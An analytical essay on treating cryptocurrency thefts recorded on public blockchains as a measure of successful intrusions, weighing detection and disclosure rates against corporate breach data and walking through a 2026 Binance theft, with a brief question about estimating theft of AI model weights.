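# Cryptocurrency thefts on public blockchains as a record of successful intrusions

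## Base rates, intrusions and what a public blockchain records

Cryptocurrency theft is the transfer of digital coins out of their owner's control without permission. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies run on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers of transfers that anyone can read and no single party can erase. When a thief moves coins, the ledger keeps a lasting record of the amount, time and receiving address. Few other computer crimes leave a comparable public record. An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes anything. It leaves traces mostly on the victim's own machines, and most victims never find those traces or never publish what they found.

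A public blockchain gives a much better count of successful attacks than the usual lists of known break-ins, but only of those that end in on-chain theft. An on-chain theft is an unauthorised transfer of coins recorded on a public blockchain. An attacker who spends a month inside a company's network and leaves with nothing has carried out an intrusion but not an on-chain theft.

### Events over exposure

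A base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for those events to occur. For thefts from companies, exposure is commonly measured in firm-years. One firm-year is one firm holding coins for one year.

In an invented example, 200 firms hold coins for five years, or 1,000 firm-years, and thieves succeed against them 30 times. The base rate is 30 / 1,000, or 0.03 thefts per firm-year. The founder of a similar new firm could start from a risk of roughly 3% a year, then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the firm.

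Now suppose that only 12 of the 30 thefts ever become public. An analyst who divides the published cases by the same 1,000 firm-years gets 0.012, less than half the true rate. Nothing in the arithmetic gives a warning, because a firm with a secret theft looks exactly like a firm that had a quiet year. More generally, if each theft has the same chance *q* of entering the public record, then on average

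recorded rate = *q* × true rate.

Since *q* cannot be larger than 1, missing events can only lower the expected rate. Here *q* is 0.4, and dividing 0.012 by 0.4 gives the true rate of 0.03. But to make this correction, the analyst needs to know *q*, which depends on cases that no outsider has seen.

Mistakes about exposure can also make the rate too high. If the analyst knows of all 30 thefts but only half the firms, the result is 30 / 500, twice the true rate. Even a complete list of thefts therefore doesn't give a base rate without a count of firms. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a research paper for Japan's financial regulator, reproduces yearly counts of cryptocurrency hacks from the analytics firm TRM Labs: 179 in 2022, 180 in 2023, 159 in 2024 and 147 in 2025. The count fell by 18% from 2023 to 2025. Whether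 a typical firm became safer depends on how many firms held coins each year, which the counts don't include. If the number of firms had dropped by a third over the same period, the rate per firm would have risen.

While the number of thefts fell, the yearly loss in the same series rose from $1.85 billion to $2.87 billion, and a single theft, from the exchange Bybit, made up about half of the 2025 figure. Measuring exposure in firm-years gives a giant exchange the same weight as a start-up with four employees. An analyst who cares about the money at risk might prefer to measure exposure in dollars held per year, and would get a different rate from the same thefts.

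### How a transfer works

Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, set out its basic design in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*. The paper defines a coin as a chain of digital signatures. Each owner signs the coin over to the next, and anyone can check the signatures back along the chain.

A user's software chooses a private key, which is a very large secret number. It uses the private key to calculate a public key, then uses the public key to calculate an address, a short string of characters that works somewhat like an account number. Reversing these calculations is computationally infeasible, so the owner can share the address without giving away the private key.

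To make a payment, the owner's software writes a transaction that states the recipient's address, the amount, and which earlier transaction delivered the coins. The software then signs the transaction with the private key. Only someone with that key could have produced the signature, and anyone can verify it with the public key. The software broadcasts the signed transaction to the network's nodes, computers that hold copies of the ledger. The nodes check that the signature is valid and that the owner hasn't already spent the coins. If both checks pass, one node adds the transaction to the end of the ledger as part of a block, a batch of transactions, and the others add the same block to their copies.

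Each block contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the block before it. Altering an old payment would change its block's fingerprint and break the link to the next block, which any node would detect. In Bitcoin, making a block also takes a great deal of computing. Someone who wants to rewrite a payment must redo the work for its block and every block since, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of displacing a payment with one block on top of it, and less than a 0.1% chance with five. If the attacker has 30% of the power, the recipient has to wait for 24 blocks to bring the chance below 0.1%. Ethereum, the network whose coin is ether, chains its blocks together in the same way, but now relies on deposits that a dishonest block maker can lose instead of on computing work.

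Even an attacker who won this race couldn't use it to take other people's coins. Honest nodes reject any payment without a valid signature, so the most he could do is cancel one of his own payments and spend the money again. A thief who wants someone else's coins usually goes after the private key, or the people and machines that sign with it. On networks that run programs, he may instead exploit a mistake in a program that holds coins. Once a thief has the key, the network treats his transactions exactly as it would treat the owner's, and there is no bank or dispute process to reverse them. Nakamoto wanted payments to be impractical to reverse so that buyers couldn't take the goods and then claim their money back. As a result, after a theft only the thief can sign the coins back to their owner.

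An entry on the ledger records addresses and amounts but no names. Nakamoto compared it to the tape of a stock exchange, which gives the time and size of each trade but not the parties. The entry also doesn't show whether the transfer was a theft. That information has to come from outside the ledger, usually from the owner of the funds.

Irreversibility has exceptions. In 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million in ether from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the network's software that returned the money. A minority refused and kept using the old version, which survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects many later interventions and cites a scan of 166 blockchain networks, in which 16 had working functions for freezing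 funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. After a theft from the trading service Cetus in 2025, for instance, the Sui network froze $162 million, and a vote with 90.9% support approved its recovery. Rescues like these need many people to agree in public, so reversed thefts are, if anything, better known than the rest.

### Wallets, exchanges and issuers

Coins always stay on the ledger, and their owner keeps the key, usually in a wallet. The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses and signs transactions for the user.

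The important difference between wallets, for theft, is whether the key can be reached from the internet. A hot wallet is an address whose key sits on internet-connected systems, so payments can go out quickly and automatically. A cold wallet's key stays offline, perhaps on a device in a safe, and someone has to take deliberate steps to sign with it. Exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and sell coins, hold most customer funds in cold wallets and a smaller portion in hot ones to process withdrawals (White 2026, *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*). An intruder who takes control of the machines behind a hot wallet may need only minutes to empty it. Cold wallets are harder to rob, but Deloitte Tohmatsu describes attackers who tricked the legitimate signers into approving a malicious transfer.

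An exchange also keeps its own records, which are easy to confuse with the public ledger. When a customer deposits a bitcoin, the coin moves on-chain to an address that the exchange controls, and the exchange credits the customer in a private database. If that customer sells the bitcoin to another customer of the same exchange, the exchange updates their balances in its database, but the coin stays at the same address and the sale does not appear on the public ledger. A criminal who breaks into the database and credits himself with a balance also leaves no trace on the ledger. He has committed an intrusion and perhaps a fraud, but no on-chain theft occurs until he withdraws coins that aren't his.

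The kind of coin stolen also matters. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could cancel them. Their networks' rules create new coins as a reward for making blocks. A stablecoin has an issuer, which promises to redeem each coin for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The best known are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. These coins are entries in a program on a blockchain, and the issuer can use that program to blacklist an address, which stops any of the issuer's coins from leaving it. A thief with the private key can still sign transactions but cannot move those coins.

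Under US law, issuers are now expected to have this power. The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) lets trading services offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States only if the company is technically able to obey, and will obey, lawful orders, including orders to freeze or destroy coins. Issuers have frozen large amounts, though estimates vary. *StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, cites totals of over $4 billion in USDT and over $1 billion in USDC. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) adds up the balance that each address in its dataset held just before the freeze took effect, and arrives at $1.4 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC. It also found that Tether had destroyed about $25 million of blacklisted coins while recovering funds.

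A stablecoin issuer has to act quickly to freeze stolen funds, because it cannot freeze them once the thief has swapped the coins for ether. In October 2026, Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion of the funds stolen from the exchange Binance, by White's early count. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) put the total stolen at $6.3 billion. A freeze does not change the number of thefts used to calculate a base rate. It stops the coins at the thief's address, but the transfer that brought them there stays on the ledger, so a theft counts even if all the funds are recovered.

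### Model weights

Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

Developers guard a model's weights because nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing them. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a finished model to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026)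 point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights are discrete digital objects, whereas know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are therefore easier to secure, but a thief can take the whole model in one successful copy.

When someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has the originals and the model answers users as before, so the theft can go unnoticed. An exchange whose coins are stolen no longer has them, and anyone can watch them move between addresses. Can the nearly complete record of cryptocurrency thefts be used to estimate how often thefts of weights succeed?

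## Why most successful intrusions never become public

The chance *q* that an intrusion enters the public record is the product of two other chances. Someone other than the intruder has to discover the intrusion, which happens with probability *d*. Then someone who knows about it has to make it public, which happens with probability *r*. So

*q* = *d* × *r*,

and if *N* intrusions succeed, the expected number of public cases is *N* × *d* × *r*.

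Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 intrusions succeed in a year, with *d* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.25. Victims or outsiders discover 40 of them, and 10 become public. Of the 90 that don't, 30 are kept secret by people who know about them, and 60 are known only to the intruders. A new law or an anonymous survey might reveal some of the 30, but would reveal none of the 60. An analyst who corrects only for secrecy divides the 10 public cases by 0.25 and gets 40, still far short of 100. The same 10 cases would also be consistent with 400 intrusions if *d* were 0.1 and *r* were unchanged.

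Measuring *d* directly would require a list of intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the evidence on discovery is indirect. The evidence on disclosure is somewhat better.

### How victims find out

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and also for incidents involving North Korean IT workers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a system at will, lasted 393 days on average.

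These data include only intrusions that somebody found, at organisations that then brought in Mandiant, so they don't show that defenders catch half of all intruders within two weeks. In the example above, if half of the 40 discovered intrusions came to light within 14 days, that is only 20 of the 100. The median would be the same with 60 undiscovered intrusions or 6,000. Better detection can even raise the median. A company that inspects its routers for the first time and finds a spy who arrived a year ago adds a very long dwell time to the statistics.

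Mandiant also records who noticed first.

| Who noticed first, 2025 | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, who told the victim | 14% | 44% |

In nearly half of all cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from somebody else. Ransomware attackers, who typically lock a victim's files and demand payment for the key, have to contact the victim to get paid, so *d* must be close to 1 for those attacks. An intruder who wants only data has no reason to make contact. That leaves the victim's own staff, or outsiders who happen to find the evidence, to discover the intrusion.

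Some intruders stay hidden for a year or more because they use devices that few defenders monitor. Companies usually run monitoring software on their laptops and servers, but routers and remote-access appliances typically can't run it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that target these devices for that reason. The groups' malware may exist only in a device's memory, and the device has little storage where an investigator could find traces. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so if an intruder got in 393 days ago, the logs from roughly the first ten months are gone.

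Even after discovering an intrusion, the victim may never learn what the intruder took because of the missing logs. A data theft is therefore less likely to be discovered than the intrusion in which it happened. However, Mandiant notes that an organisation that can't establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose a theft that never occurred.

### What victims do once they know

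In July 2022, FBI agents gained access to the control panel of Hive, an international ransomware gang. Over seven months, they used it to identify victims and offer decryption keys to more than 1,300 of them, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. The FBI could therefore see victims who had never contacted it. When the operation ended in January 2023, the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only about 20% of Hive's victims worldwide had reported a problem to law enforcement (Kochman, 2023, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*).

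Hive's victims could hardly overlook locked files, so the 20% almost entirely reflects what organisations do after discovery. It isn't quite *r*, because a victim can tell the police without telling the public, and a gang can publish the name of a victim who has told nobody. Wray gave the figure as a round number at a press conference, and it covers only one gang. It may be high for ransomware in general, because most of Hive's victims were American critical infrastructure organisations, such as schools and hospitals. In Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), Austin Berglas, a former FBI agent, said that such organisations had become much better at calling the bureau. Other former officials told Axios that they had expected a much lower figure.

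Investigators rarely see the criminals' own list of victims, so researchers usually have to infer the missing cases from the overlap between separate lists or from some other source of variation. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) uses the overlap method for the Netherlands.

Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, used the differences between US state laws. By 2014 nearly every state required organisations to notify people whose personal data they had exposed. In some states the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, published the notification letters. Some laws also required organisations to notify credit reporting agencies. Many let an organisation say nothing if it judged that its customers were unlikely to be harmed.

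The researchers took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 from a list kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center and compared the number per firm across states and sectors. They assumed that a hospital is equally likely to be breached in any state. If so, the remaining differences between states come from the reporting laws and the researchers' control variables. States whose attorney general published the letters had 43% more reported breaches, and states that required notice to credit agencies had 34% more. States with the exemption for harmless breaches had 21% fewer.

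Bisogni and colleagues used these effects to predict that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had published the letters, required notice to credit agencies and dropped the exemption. The list contained 781, so on this estimate 483 breaches stayed hidden that year because of weaker laws, and the public saw about 62% of the breaches it would have seen under strict laws everywhere. The 62% is best read as a ceiling on *r*, because even strict laws would not reveal breaches that organisations illegally fail to report or that nobody has detected.

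The estimate is also rougher than a figure like 1,264 suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publishing the letters runs from 7% to 93%. The list assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, but the duty to notify depends on where the customers live. A national company may also follow the strictest law everywhere. The effects kept the same direction when the researchers left out finance and general business, the sectors with the most national companies. The breaches include lost laptops and misaddressed emails as well as hacking.

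Companies have more reason to hide serious breaches than minor ones, but a simple count treats them all alike. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines 276 attacks on US public companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, an outsider discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. Outsiders also discovered the other 86, which the companies treated as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors.

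In the month after an attack became known, share prices fell relative to the market by an average of 0.72% if the company had disclosed the attack and 3.56% if it had withheld it. Some of that gap could be a penalty for the concealment itself. Other measures also suggest that withheld attacks did more damage, but they are weaker evidence. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32, a difference significant only at the 9% level. The companies' own damage estimates were three times as high for withheld attacks, but only 32 such estimates existed.

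Amir and colleagues also used a model in which managers disclose an attack once investors see roughly a 40% chance that there has been one. This figure is not the share of attacks that companies hide. Managers in the model want to protect the share price. Investors know that some companies conceal attacks, so they discount the price of a silent company by *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability they give to a hidden attack and *L* is the average loss from one. Managers disclose an attack only if the loss from it would be smaller than this discount. The researchers used the 3.56% fall as *L*. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the discount, the discount is twice their average, or 1.44%. Hence *p* = 1.44 / 3.56, which is about 0.40.

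The study can't measure how many attacks companies successfully hid. The 47 withheld cases all came to light anyway, so their 25% share of the 190 disclosed and withheld cases has no clear relation to the true share of attacks that companies withhold. I think the study's main contribution to the problem of counting is its evidence that *r* falls as the damage rises.

 

UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes an analysis of attorney-general databases in eight states, in which larger breaches took longer to be reported. Counts for the most recent years are therefore likely to be too low, particularly for the most serious cases.

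### Reasons for silence, and laws against it

Victims of intrusions often have little to gain from talking about them. According to Axios, organisations fear that investigators will demand broad access to their networks, that their names will appear in later lawsuits, or that the attackers will leak sensitive files in revenge. In a 2021 survey by the security firm Talion, about 45% of security professionals thought that involving law enforcement would slow down recovery. Other victims have more urgent things to do, and Berglas compared them to people whose house is on fire. Some ransomware victims pay quietly to avoid bad publicity, as ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* points out, so the FBI's complaint figures don't include them.

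Public companies that don't disclose an attack usually say it was immaterial. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Amir, Levi and Livne suspect that the true reason is litigation, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. A company avoids those lawsuits if the attack stays secret.

The chance of being found out seems to affect whether companies disclose an intrusion more than the penalty for hiding it does. Bisogni and colleagues found no significant effect from caps on penalties or from customers' right to sue over a missing notice, but they found a clear effect from notifying credit agencies, which might pass the news on. In Amir and colleagues' data, an average of 14 stock analysts followed the companies that disclosed, compared with 10 for those that withheld. Both results fit the idea that companies disclose when they expect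 the intrusion to become public anyway, though neither proves that fear of exposure is the cause.

Legislators have tried to raise *r* by making disclosure compulsory. State laws on personal data do this, and so does the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority of a breach and to inform the people affected when it threatens their rights and freedoms (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*). Some newer laws set separate duties for AI developers.

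The main disclosure rule for US public companies comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2023, it has required them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) within four business days. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, which can be well after it discovers the intrusion. The Attorney General can also allow a delay on national security grounds, as the guide *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* notes.

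Five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal its incident disclosure requirement. The requirement was still in force in April 2026, when the same groups repeated their request in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that they would accept a much narrower version with legal protection for companies' forward-looking statements.

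A broader federal duty is pending under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July 2026 CISA expected to finish the detailed rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), but on 10 November the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Even once the rule takes effect, a report to CISA won't by itself make a case public. All these laws act on *r*, since an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't found.

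### Why espionage is the worst case

Thieves who steal payment cards have to use or sell them, and the resulting fraud can reveal where the cards were stolen. Customers and card companies exposed the 2013 breach of the retailer Target in this way, before Target confirmed it. A spy who copies design documents or source code can read them for years without producing such evidence. The spy makes no ransom demand, the victim's systems keep working, and the victim still has the originals. State-backed groups also have the patience and tools to avoid detection.

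The SolarWinds case shows how long an intrusion can go undetected, even when thousands of organizations could discover it. Intruders entered SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network management software, in September 2019, according to the company's timeline. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They hid a backdoor in a software update that customers began to receive in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies. Nobody identified the backdoor until December 2020, 15 months after the first access, when FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network and traced it to the update. If the intruders hadn't targeted FireEye, a security firm, the operation might have gone on for much longer.

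F5, a US company whose equipment manages traffic on corporate networks, discovered a state-backed intruder on 9 August 2025. The intruder had long-term access to F5's systems and had copied source code and information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed. Bloomberg reported that the access went back to late 2023. F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it, because the Justice Department had approved a delay under the SEC's disclosure rule. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since publishing sooner might have helped other attackers, but the example shows that a government that wants companies to disclose intrusions can also have reasons to keep one quiet.

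F5 eventually disclosed its breach, but a private company whose stolen files included no customer data might have had no legal duty to tell the public. The notification laws for personal data don't cover source code, and the SEC rule doesn't cover most private companies. Even a public company may struggle to decide whether the theft of a design is material when any harm would come years later from a foreign competitor.

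Espionage groups made up 16% of the clusters of hostile activity that Mandiant observed in 2025, compared with 41% for financially motivated groups. Those shares cover only discovered intrusions, so if spies are harder to discover than criminals, the spies' share of all intrusions is larger.

The difference can be big. Suppose that the 100 intrusions in the earlier example consist of 60 by criminals, with *d* = 0.6, and 40 by spies, with *d* = 0.1, and that *r* is 0.25 for both, although that is high for espionage. Defenders discover 36 criminal intrusions and 4 by spies, of which 9 and 1 become public. The totals are still 40 discovered and 10 public, so the overall *q* is still 0.1. But an analyst who divides the single public espionage case by 0.1 will estimate 10 espionage intrusions, when there were 40.

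## Why cryptocurrency thefts become public within hours or days

On 29 October 2026 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, acknowledged a problem about 70 minutes after stolen coins began leaving its wallets. By then an outside researcher had raised the alarm and two other companies had started freezing the money. F5, by contrast, waited 67 days to tell the public about an intruder it had already found.

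Binance had less choice about disclosure than F5. Strangers could watch its coins move, and every minute it delayed warning others risked making more of them unrecoverable. Pressures like these affect *d*, the chance that anyone discovers a theft, or *r*, the chance that a discovered theft becomes public, though most would have little effect alone.

### The Binance theft by the clock

The thieves emptied Binance's hot wallets on ten blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* puts the total at about $6.36 billion. TRM sells cryptocurrency tracing, so publicity about a theft it can trace helps its business. Most of the coins left within about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), from TRM's competitor Chainalysis, which also sells tracing, puts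 the start at about 20:20. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) supports the earlier time. Binance later dated the intrusion itself to June, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

Most of the times below for the first hour and a half come from *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). The times for the attribution come from *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (Reuters, 2026) and *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe).

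| Time (UTC) | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 20:05 | 0 | Coins begin leaving Binance's hot wallets |
| 20:38 | 33 minutes | Taylor Monahan, of the security group SEAL, contacts Tether |
| By 21:14 | 69 minutes at most | Tether and Circle begin freezing coins |
| 21:15 | 70 minutes | Binance acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
| 21:18 | 73 minutes | Circle's chief executive announces a freeze of over $800 million |
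| About 21:25 | 80 minutes | Tether's chief executive announces a freeze of over $1.5 billion |
| 30 October, by 04:33 | 8.5 hours | Reuters reports that TRM blames North Korea |
| 31 October | 2 days | The FBI blames North Korea |

Monahan's message was private, so someone other than the thieves knew of the theft at least 37 minutes before Binance told the public. Unless Binance's own staff noticed sooner, that was the whole gap between discovery and disclosure.

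The thieves spent that hour trying to get rid of their stablecoins, about half of the haul, because the issuers could freeze them. Chainalysis reports that they moved $500 million of the stablecoins into a wallet set up for swapping. Over nearly 20 minutes, they swapped $325 million of these for ether worth $285 million, a loss of 12%. Ten minutes later they sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets, probably to stay ahead of a freeze.

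*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle $1.1 billion, together somewhat more than the $2.3 billion the two companies had announced by 21:25. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total frozen at nearly $2.7 billion, including coins that the Arbitrum network's security council froze. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether.

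### How anyone notices

An exchange knows how many coins it should have, and after a theft it has fewer. This pushes *d* close to 1 for any owner who checks, but does not raise *r*. If Binance had kept the same coins on a private ledger that only its staff could read, it would still have noticed that $6 billion was missing. Like F5, it would have had a serious incident that only it and the intruder knew about, and its lawyers could have discussed what to say and when.

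Outsiders can see transfers on the public ledger, but they can't identify a theft from the transfers alone, because a thief with signing power produces valid transactions. On Ethereum, the Binance thieves submitted properly signed authorisations that let a Binance wallet run their code, then used that code to transfer out its contents. Chainalysis found that other Binance wallets seemed to have sent their coins in ordinary signed transfers. To anyone who didn't know who owned the wallets, the thefts would have looked like large payments by a wealthy owner.

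The ledger preserves evidence better than the victim's own computers do. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, as saying that the attacker used a self-destruct mechanism to destroy tools and traces, which made the investigation harder. Binance first blamed one engineer's laptop and later found further points of breach. Outsiders had worked out the amount stolen within hours, because nothing the attacker did on Binance's computers could remove a transfer from the blockchain. Permanence also gives investigators more time, since an old transfer, unlike a deleted log, remains available to anyone.

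Outsiders need to know whose coins are moving to recognise a theft as it happens. Public websites and analytics firms attach names to addresses, especially those of large exchanges. Blockworks' *Binance cold wallet sent $3.9 billion worth of USDT* describes a transfer in November 2023 that the website TronScan listed as going from a wallet labelled "Binance-Cold 2" to one labelled "Binance 3". Readers could therefore tell that Binance was moving its own money. Without the second label, the transfer would have looked like an enormous withdrawal from cold storage.

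Labels have gaps, and the firms that maintain them don't always agree. BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) relies on the company's own database of labels, and says it can't always classify money that reaches an unlabelled recipient. BlockSec sells this kind of tracing too. A wallet belonging to an individual or a small trading firm may have no public label, so if a thief empties it, outsiders may be unable to tell the theft from a sale.

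In Binance's case, observers had evidence beyond the labels. Well-known wallets on several networks emptied at nearly the same time, and the recipients then gave up 12% of a $325 million sum to swap it quickly. An exchange rearranging its own funds would have no reason to accept that loss.

Quick disclosure also depends on people watching the blockchain. Analytics firms watch because they sell alerts and investigations to exchanges, banks and police forces, and because the first firm to explain a large theft gets publicity. Independent investigators may watch to build their reputations or to help victims. Unlike an investigator looking for a spy, neither group needs the victim's permission or access to its network.

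Watchers affect *r* as well as *d*, because they can publish what they find. Suppose that victims always notice a theft. Let *v* be the chance that the victim announces it, and *w* the chance that outsiders expose a theft that the victim tries to hide. Then

*r* = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *w*.

If *v* is 0.25 and *w* is 0.9 (both invented), *r* is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.93, so nearly every theft becomes public even though three in four victims would rather say nothing. But if outsiders can identify the victim's address in only one theft in five, *w* falls to 0.18 and *r* to about 0.39. The record could therefore be almost complete for big exchanges and still miss most thefts from obscure wallets.

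The formula treats *v* as fixed, but Amir and colleagues' data on public companies suggested that a victim is more likely to announce an intrusion if it expects somebody else to do so first. Anyone with an internet connection can view the transactions on a public blockchain.

### Why the victim speaks

An exchange's customers can ask for their coins at any time. Binance suspended withdrawals after the theft, which it could hardly have done without explaining why. After withdrawals resumed, customers took out $3.6 billion more than they put in, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026).

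Even so, customers' demands wouldn't force every exchange to disclose a theft. By the time of that report, Binance had replaced about 95% of the stolen coins with corporate, emergency and insurance funds. An exchange with enough reserves could in principle cover a smaller theft without stopping withdrawals, and its customers wouldn't notice. Customer pressure raises *r* mainly when the loss is too large to cover quietly or the exchange has to shut down its systems to keep the thief out. It has no effect on a firm that lost only its own coins.

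Victims have a more direct reason to speak up quickly, because a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze stolen coins if it learns which addresses hold them before the thief swaps them. F5 had a reason to wait, but an exchange that waits even an hour can lose hundreds of millions of dollars it might have recovered.

To have stolen coins frozen, a victim only needs to contact the issuers, which it can do privately. Weeks and Kharif report that Tether and Circle acted on requests from Binance and the US government, and the freezes began before Binance's first public statement. But secrecy wouldn't have lasted long. Blacklisting an address leaves an entry on the blockchain, and Circle's chief executive linked the frozen coins to Binance three minutes after that statement.

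Private calls work even less well for bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. A lawyer quoted by The Straits Times explains that these coins can be stopped only if the thief sends them to an exchange or broker that is willing and able to freeze them, or if the police get the private keys. The victim can't predict which exchange the thief will use, so it has to warn all of them, which in practice means making the theft public. The FBI did this for Binance by publishing addresses and asking the whole industry to block them. The list had 628 addresses (Waqas, 2026, *FBI Links 628 Crypto Wallet Addresses to North Korea’s Binance Hack*). Some platforms replied that they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone.

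The benefit of disclosing a theft quickly therefore depends on what was stolen and who can still stop the funds from moving. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), by another company that sells tracing software, counts $72 million of this as frozen, or about 5%. The share was about 42% in the Binance theft, calculated from TRM's figures. About 95% of the Bybit money went through bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, and many bridges cannot freeze funds.

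Until recently, contacting Circle quickly might not have helped victims much either. According to Weeks and Kharif, Circle used to wait for a court order, which could arrive after the thief had moved the coins. Tether did not require a court order, but customers and critics complained that it acted inconsistently. If both companies now respond within an hour, future victims have a stronger reason to contact them immediately, and *r* may rise further.

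These incentives may also make larger thefts harder to keep secret, whereas in Amir and colleagues' study, the attacks that companies withheld seemed to be the more harmful ones. A larger theft from an exchange attracts more watchers, is harder to cover from reserves and leaves more money worth freezing. So *r* probably rises with the amount stolen, at least for thefts from well-known wallets. If so, a list of on-chain thefts is likely to be most complete for the largest cases, while a list of ordinary corporate breaches may be missing some of the worst.

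### Naming the thief

Investigators trace stolen coins by following each transfer to the next address until they reach one they recognise. That address might belong to an exchange, which can ask its customer for identification, or might have appeared in an earlier theft. In the Binance case, Chainalysis saw the proceeds mixing with coins stolen from another exchange, Bitget, in September. It attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, based on blockchain activity in the first few hours.

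TRM named the same group with "high confidence", but relied on off-chain intelligence as well as the ledger (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft, and TRM saw similarities between that attack and the one on Binance. The FBI issued its own statement on Binance on 31 October, and the US Secret Service also blamed the group that weekend.

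Binance was more cautious at first. When asked about North Korea on 30 October, its spokesperson said only that the company was working with law enforcement to confirm who was responsible (Associated Press, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*, 2026). North Korea routinely denies stealing cryptocurrency. Its mission in Geneva and its embassy in China did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this theft.

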